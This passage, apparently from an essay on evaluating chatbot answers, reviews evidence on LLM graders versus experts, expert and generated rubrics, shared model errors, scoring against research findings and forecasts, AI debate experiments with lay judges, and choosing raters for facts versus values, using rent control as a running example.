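A language model then grades the answers. Researchers evaluate the grader with the F1 score, which combines the share of its "yes" verdicts that are right with the share of true "yes" cases it finds. They calculate the score separately for "yes" and "no" and average the two. A perfect grader scores 1, and a coin toss scores about 0.46 on HealthBench, where physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met.

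On 101 of the *PRBench* tasks, three automatic graders scored between 0.77 and 0.80 against experts, and the experts scored 0.81 against one another. Health answers are harder to grade. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reported a score of 0.71 for GPT-4.1, HealthBench's usual grader. On a small set of HealthBench cases, *JHealthBench-L* (2026) found that automatic graders scored about 0.67 and physicians scored 0.73 against one another.

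The graders come close to the experts, but partly because the experts don't agree very well with each other. Physicians gave conflicting verdicts in 22.5% of HealthBench cases. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the odds of disagreement more than doubled when the question left out context or was ambiguous, but real medical uncertainty made no detectable difference. Answers to a question about rent control might likewise get more consistent grades if the question named the city. The improvement would probably be modest, since missing context explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

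An expert's rubric also helps when a model does the grading. When an LLM judge graded financial work in *FrontierFinance* (2026), its scores correlated with experts' grades at 0.20 without a rubric and 0.63 with one. Someone without financial training wrote the instructions for the version without a rubric, so part of the gain may come from better instructions. Nagl (2026), in *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges*, reviews the evidence on law and concludes that a task-specific rubric improves an automatic grader's agreement with people more than anything else does. But Nagl also cites a study in which attorneys ranked answers of three quality levels, and simple comparisons between pairs of answers recovered the order better than rubric scores did.

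Tests that use expert rubrics tend to stay small because each task takes a long time and suitable professionals are hard to recruit, according to *ProfBench* (2025), which itself covers only 80 tasks. A model can write the criteria instead, but the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that judges were about 27% more accurate with experts' criteria than with a model's. It also reports that a model overrates answers when it scores them with a rubric it wrote.

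*FinAutoRubric* (2026) suggests where generated rubrics go wrong. Rubrics from several automatic methods included most of the points on the experts' lists but left out the correct values. For a question about interest rates, such a rubric might award points for "states the effect on inflation" without specifying the effect, so the folk answer would pass. The paper's own method, which experts had guided, reproduced 41% to 81% of the experts' criteria with their values, depending on the test.

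A mistake in a rubric also affects every score. If a teacher who believes in learning styles writes a rubric that gives five points for matching the lesson to the pupil's style, every answer that does so gains those points, and a second teacher may well approve the criterion. A rubric can also be too narrow. German law forbids examiners to mark a defensible, well-argued solution as wrong just because it differs from the model answer, and Nagl found no study that had tested whether automatic graders follow this rule. Economics rubrics would have the same problem whenever good studies from different countries disagree.

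Existing rubrics don't cover the folk theories well either. A finance professional writing a rubric about mergers has no reason to mention rent control. *POLIS-Bench* (2025) criticizes existing tests for neglecting conflicts between values, which are central to many policy questions.

### Expert time where models disagree

Experts can do more if they skip the answers that are easy to judge. One way to find the hard ones is to ask several language models the same questions and see where their answers differ. This challenges premise 3, because those differences might reveal a shared error that lay raters' votes and confidence don't.

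He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, tried this in a project that sorts what mathematics tutors say to pupils into 30 categories, using a written guide:

1. Six models from different companies used an early version of the guide to label 6,595 remarks by tutors.
2. The researchers scored the disagreement about each remark from 0, when all six models chose the same label, to 1, when all six chose different ones. A split of five to one scores 0.25, and three to three scores 0.39.
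3. Two education experts each labelled 60 disputed remarks and gave their reasons, without seeing the models' labels. This took them a little under three hours.
4. A language model rewrote the guide using the experts' labels and reasons.

The six models then labelled 4,032 other remarks that the two experts had already labelled. Their accuracy was 53.4% with the early guide, 64.9% with the rewritten one, and 57.8% with a guide that the same experts had revised by hand over six months. When the experts only reviewed and edited a model's proposed changes, accuracy hardly moved, so it seems to matter that experts judge the cases themselves.

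The three hours understate the expert time involved, because both experts had already finished the six-month project, on which each estimated spending about 300 hours. Newcomers to the material might have given less useful reasons. The evidence also comes from a single project with two experts, and "accuracy" here means agreement with those two. Still, a developer could use the same method with LLM judges by sending economists the pairs of answers that the judges disagree about and putting the economists' reasons into a rubric.

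The method fails when all the models make the same mistake, because then no answer goes to an expert. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for numerical estimates. On three of its four sets of questions, averaging across about 15 models barely reduced their bias, whereas independent errors would have shrunk almost fourfold. Better models may not help, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the more accurate two models were, the more often they agreed when both were wrong.

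Letting models discuss their answers doesn't remove the errors they all share. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025) had three models discuss labels for texts on finance, law and biomedicine, and accuracy rose. But they treated a case as unrecoverable if none of the three had started with the right label.

In the Colombian figures, the majority was wrong on 15.7% of the questions, but all 15 models were wrong on only 1.6%, so at least one model had the right answer for about nine in ten of the majority's errors. A developer who sent an expert every question on which even one model disagreed would have caught those errors, but would probably also have sent a great many questions that the majority had got right.

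To catch mistakes that every model shares, the developer needs experts to check some of the undisputed cases too. Suppose the judges all agree about 800 pairs of answers and are wrong about 5% of them. If an expert checks 60 of these pairs at random, the chance of finding at least one error is about 95%. One error isn't enough to locate the others, but if it comes from a folk theory about prices, the developer can search for other answers that rely on that theory.

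### Scoring answers against findings and outcomes

Where researchers have measured an effect, a developer can rate an answer by comparing it with their results rather than relying on opinion. Popularity then doesn't improve an answer's rating, so premise 4 fails for every claim that the evidence covers.

To score an answer about rent control this way, the developer would split it into separate claims, look up the studies of each effect, and check that the answer gets the direction and rough size right. EconCausal shows that models can collect thousands of such findings with fairly few errors. In medicine, graders can also use official guidelines. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a suggestion that tests based on experts' opinions instead of guidelines may produce more disagreement. The nearest equivalents in psychology and policy are systematic reviews, such as the one on prison visits, but most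 questions users ask probably have no such review.

An answer can also mislead by omission, even if every claim in it passes a check. For example, an answer might include only the true claim that rent control helped San Francisco's tenants stay in their homes. The developer therefore also needs to write a rubric that lists what a good answer must mention.

Developers can score forecasts once the outcomes are known, usually with the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose one model gives a 70% chance that inflation will be below 2% next December, and another gives 100%. If the true chance is 70%, the first model's expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, and the second's is 0.3 × 1 = 0.30. Over many such forecasts, the first model will have the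 better average score, even if raters prefer certainty.

Outcomes arrive slowly and, on their own, don't show what the advice caused. Nearly all the teenagers in *Scared Straight!* stayed out of trouble at first, so a developer who scored advice by what happened next would reward the harmful advice "take your son to the prison". Outcomes are a sound standard for forecasts, but they work for advice only if there is a comparison group.

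### Letting lay raters hear both sides

The remedies described so far take the judgment away from lay raters or narrow it. Debate challenges premise 2 by leaving the judgment with them and trying to improve it. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person reads the exchange and decides which is right. The hope is that a false argument is easier to expose than to defend, so the judge can recognise a correct answer they couldn't have worked out alone.

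In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell conjecture that debate amplifies a judge's strengths and weaknesses, helping judges above some threshold of ability and harming those below it. A biased judge who is willing to adjust when a debater points out the bias would reach better verdicts, but one who welcomes arguments that confirm the bias would reach worse ones, because the debaters would learn to supply such arguments. Irving and Askell call this only an intuition, and add that the threshold could differ widely from question to question, so the same person might be a good enough judge of a debate about oil prices but not of one about interest rates.

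In one of their informal trials, which used computer scientists as debaters, the lay judge sided with the debater who was lying because the judge had misunderstood the question and the honest debater never noticed. They let the judge ask questions in the next trial.

Two later experiments tested people who started with firm or mistaken beliefs. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) recruited 34 Americans with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who judged claims that experts had already checked against journal articles. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used little-known scientific and technical subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, and chose judges so that about half began with a false belief. Both compared debate with a single AI adviser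 that argued for the right answer half of the time. The table shows the judges' accuracy before and after.

| Judges | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, mainstream views | 63% → 56% | 64% → 71% |
| Rahman and colleagues, sceptics | 59% → 64% | 62% → 69% |
| Carro and colleagues | 51% → 49% | 41% → 58% |

Reading one fluent chatbot answer is much like hearing from a single adviser. In the COVID-19 experiment, about half of the judges who were right at first gave up the right answer when the adviser argued for the wrong one. Debate protected judges from this and left them better calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.23 against 0.34.

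Debate corrected people less often when they were confident in a wrong answer, and these are the raters who matter most here. Among judges who began with a wrong answer, it corrected 62% of those with low confidence but only 33% of those with high confidence. The single adviser corrected 42% of the confident ones, though the difference could be due to chance. After a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, judges were right 58% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Taking a vote among several judges who had each read the debate raised accuracy to 62.5%.

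Neither experiment found a group of people whom debate made less accurate on average, so there is no sign yet of human judges below the threshold. The AI judges fit the conjecture better. Debate raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 91% to 93% when Carro and colleagues instructed it to hold the correct general belief, and lowered it from 13% to 8% when they instructed it to hold the false one. GPT-5.2 with false beliefs also got worse, but three other commercial models improved, and instructed beliefs may not affect a judge the way sincere ones do. These results are a reason not to replace the human judge of a debate with a model trained on lay ratings.

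No one in these experiments judged questions about economics. Debaters can defend some folk theories with evidence that is true but misleading. Someone arguing for learning styles, for example, could truthfully cite the review that found a small average benefit. The opponent would have to know that few of the review's results showed the pattern that would support the theory, and explain why that matters to a reader who has already heard about the benefit. Households seem to hold their view of interest rates less firmly, so an honest debater may find it easier to win on that topic.

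### Who rates the values in an answer

Most of these remedies give experts more influence, which raises a democratic objection. Economists know more than other people about what rent control does, but they have no special right to decide whether a city should have it. If economists rate whole answers, a chatbot could learn their political views along with their findings.

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three reasons a rater's opinion might count. Raters may be applying the developer's own views to new cases. They may be providing evidence about a fact, in which case the developer should choose them for their knowledge. Or they may have some authority as members of the public whom the system will affect, in which case they should be a representative sample. Coyne recommends splitting the rating task into parts and choosing raters separately for each.

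Suppose a user asks whether their city should cap rents, and a chatbot gives the answer in the left-hand column.

| Sentence in the answer | Who rates it | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| "When San Francisco extended rent control, tenants in the affected buildings were more likely to stay." | Anyone who can check the study | Correct |
| "Landlords cut the supply of rental housing in those buildings by 15%." | Anyone who can check the study | Correct |
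| "The same would happen in your city." | Housing economists | Too confident, since it rests on one city |
| "Protecting current tenants matters more than helping people who are looking for a home." | A representative group of residents | They divide, say 55% to 45% |
| "So your city should cap rents." | Nobody on its own | Depends on the two sentences before it |

The economists' verdict on the third sentence is a correction, so the chatbot should learn to write "might" there. The residents' 55% instead shows that reasonable people disagree, so a better answer would say that a cap makes sense for someone who puts current tenants first and much less sense for someone who doesn't. Disagreement between raters also means different things in the two cases. An economist who keeps contradicting the published figures may be a poor rater, but a tenant who keeps disagreeing with landlords is doing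 what the developer asked.

It is safer for the developer to check the facts first and show residents only the answers that pass than to add the two sets of ratings together. If the ratings are added and 70% of residents prefer an answer that leaves out the 15% fall, their preference could outweigh a small penalty for the omission. Residents who see only accurate answers can still reward the one that is clearest or treats their concerns most fairly. They also need the facts themselves, since someone may favour a cap to help newcomers because they believe it lowers every rent in the city.

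A single statement can mix facts and values. Calling a rent "excessive" both describes it and judges it, and choosing which effects to mention also involves values. An economist may think of supply and forget that a family wants to stay near its school. Residents could therefore start by listing the effects they care about, such as evictions, repairs and the wait for a flat. Economists could then report what studies have found about each effect and note any that nobody has studied.
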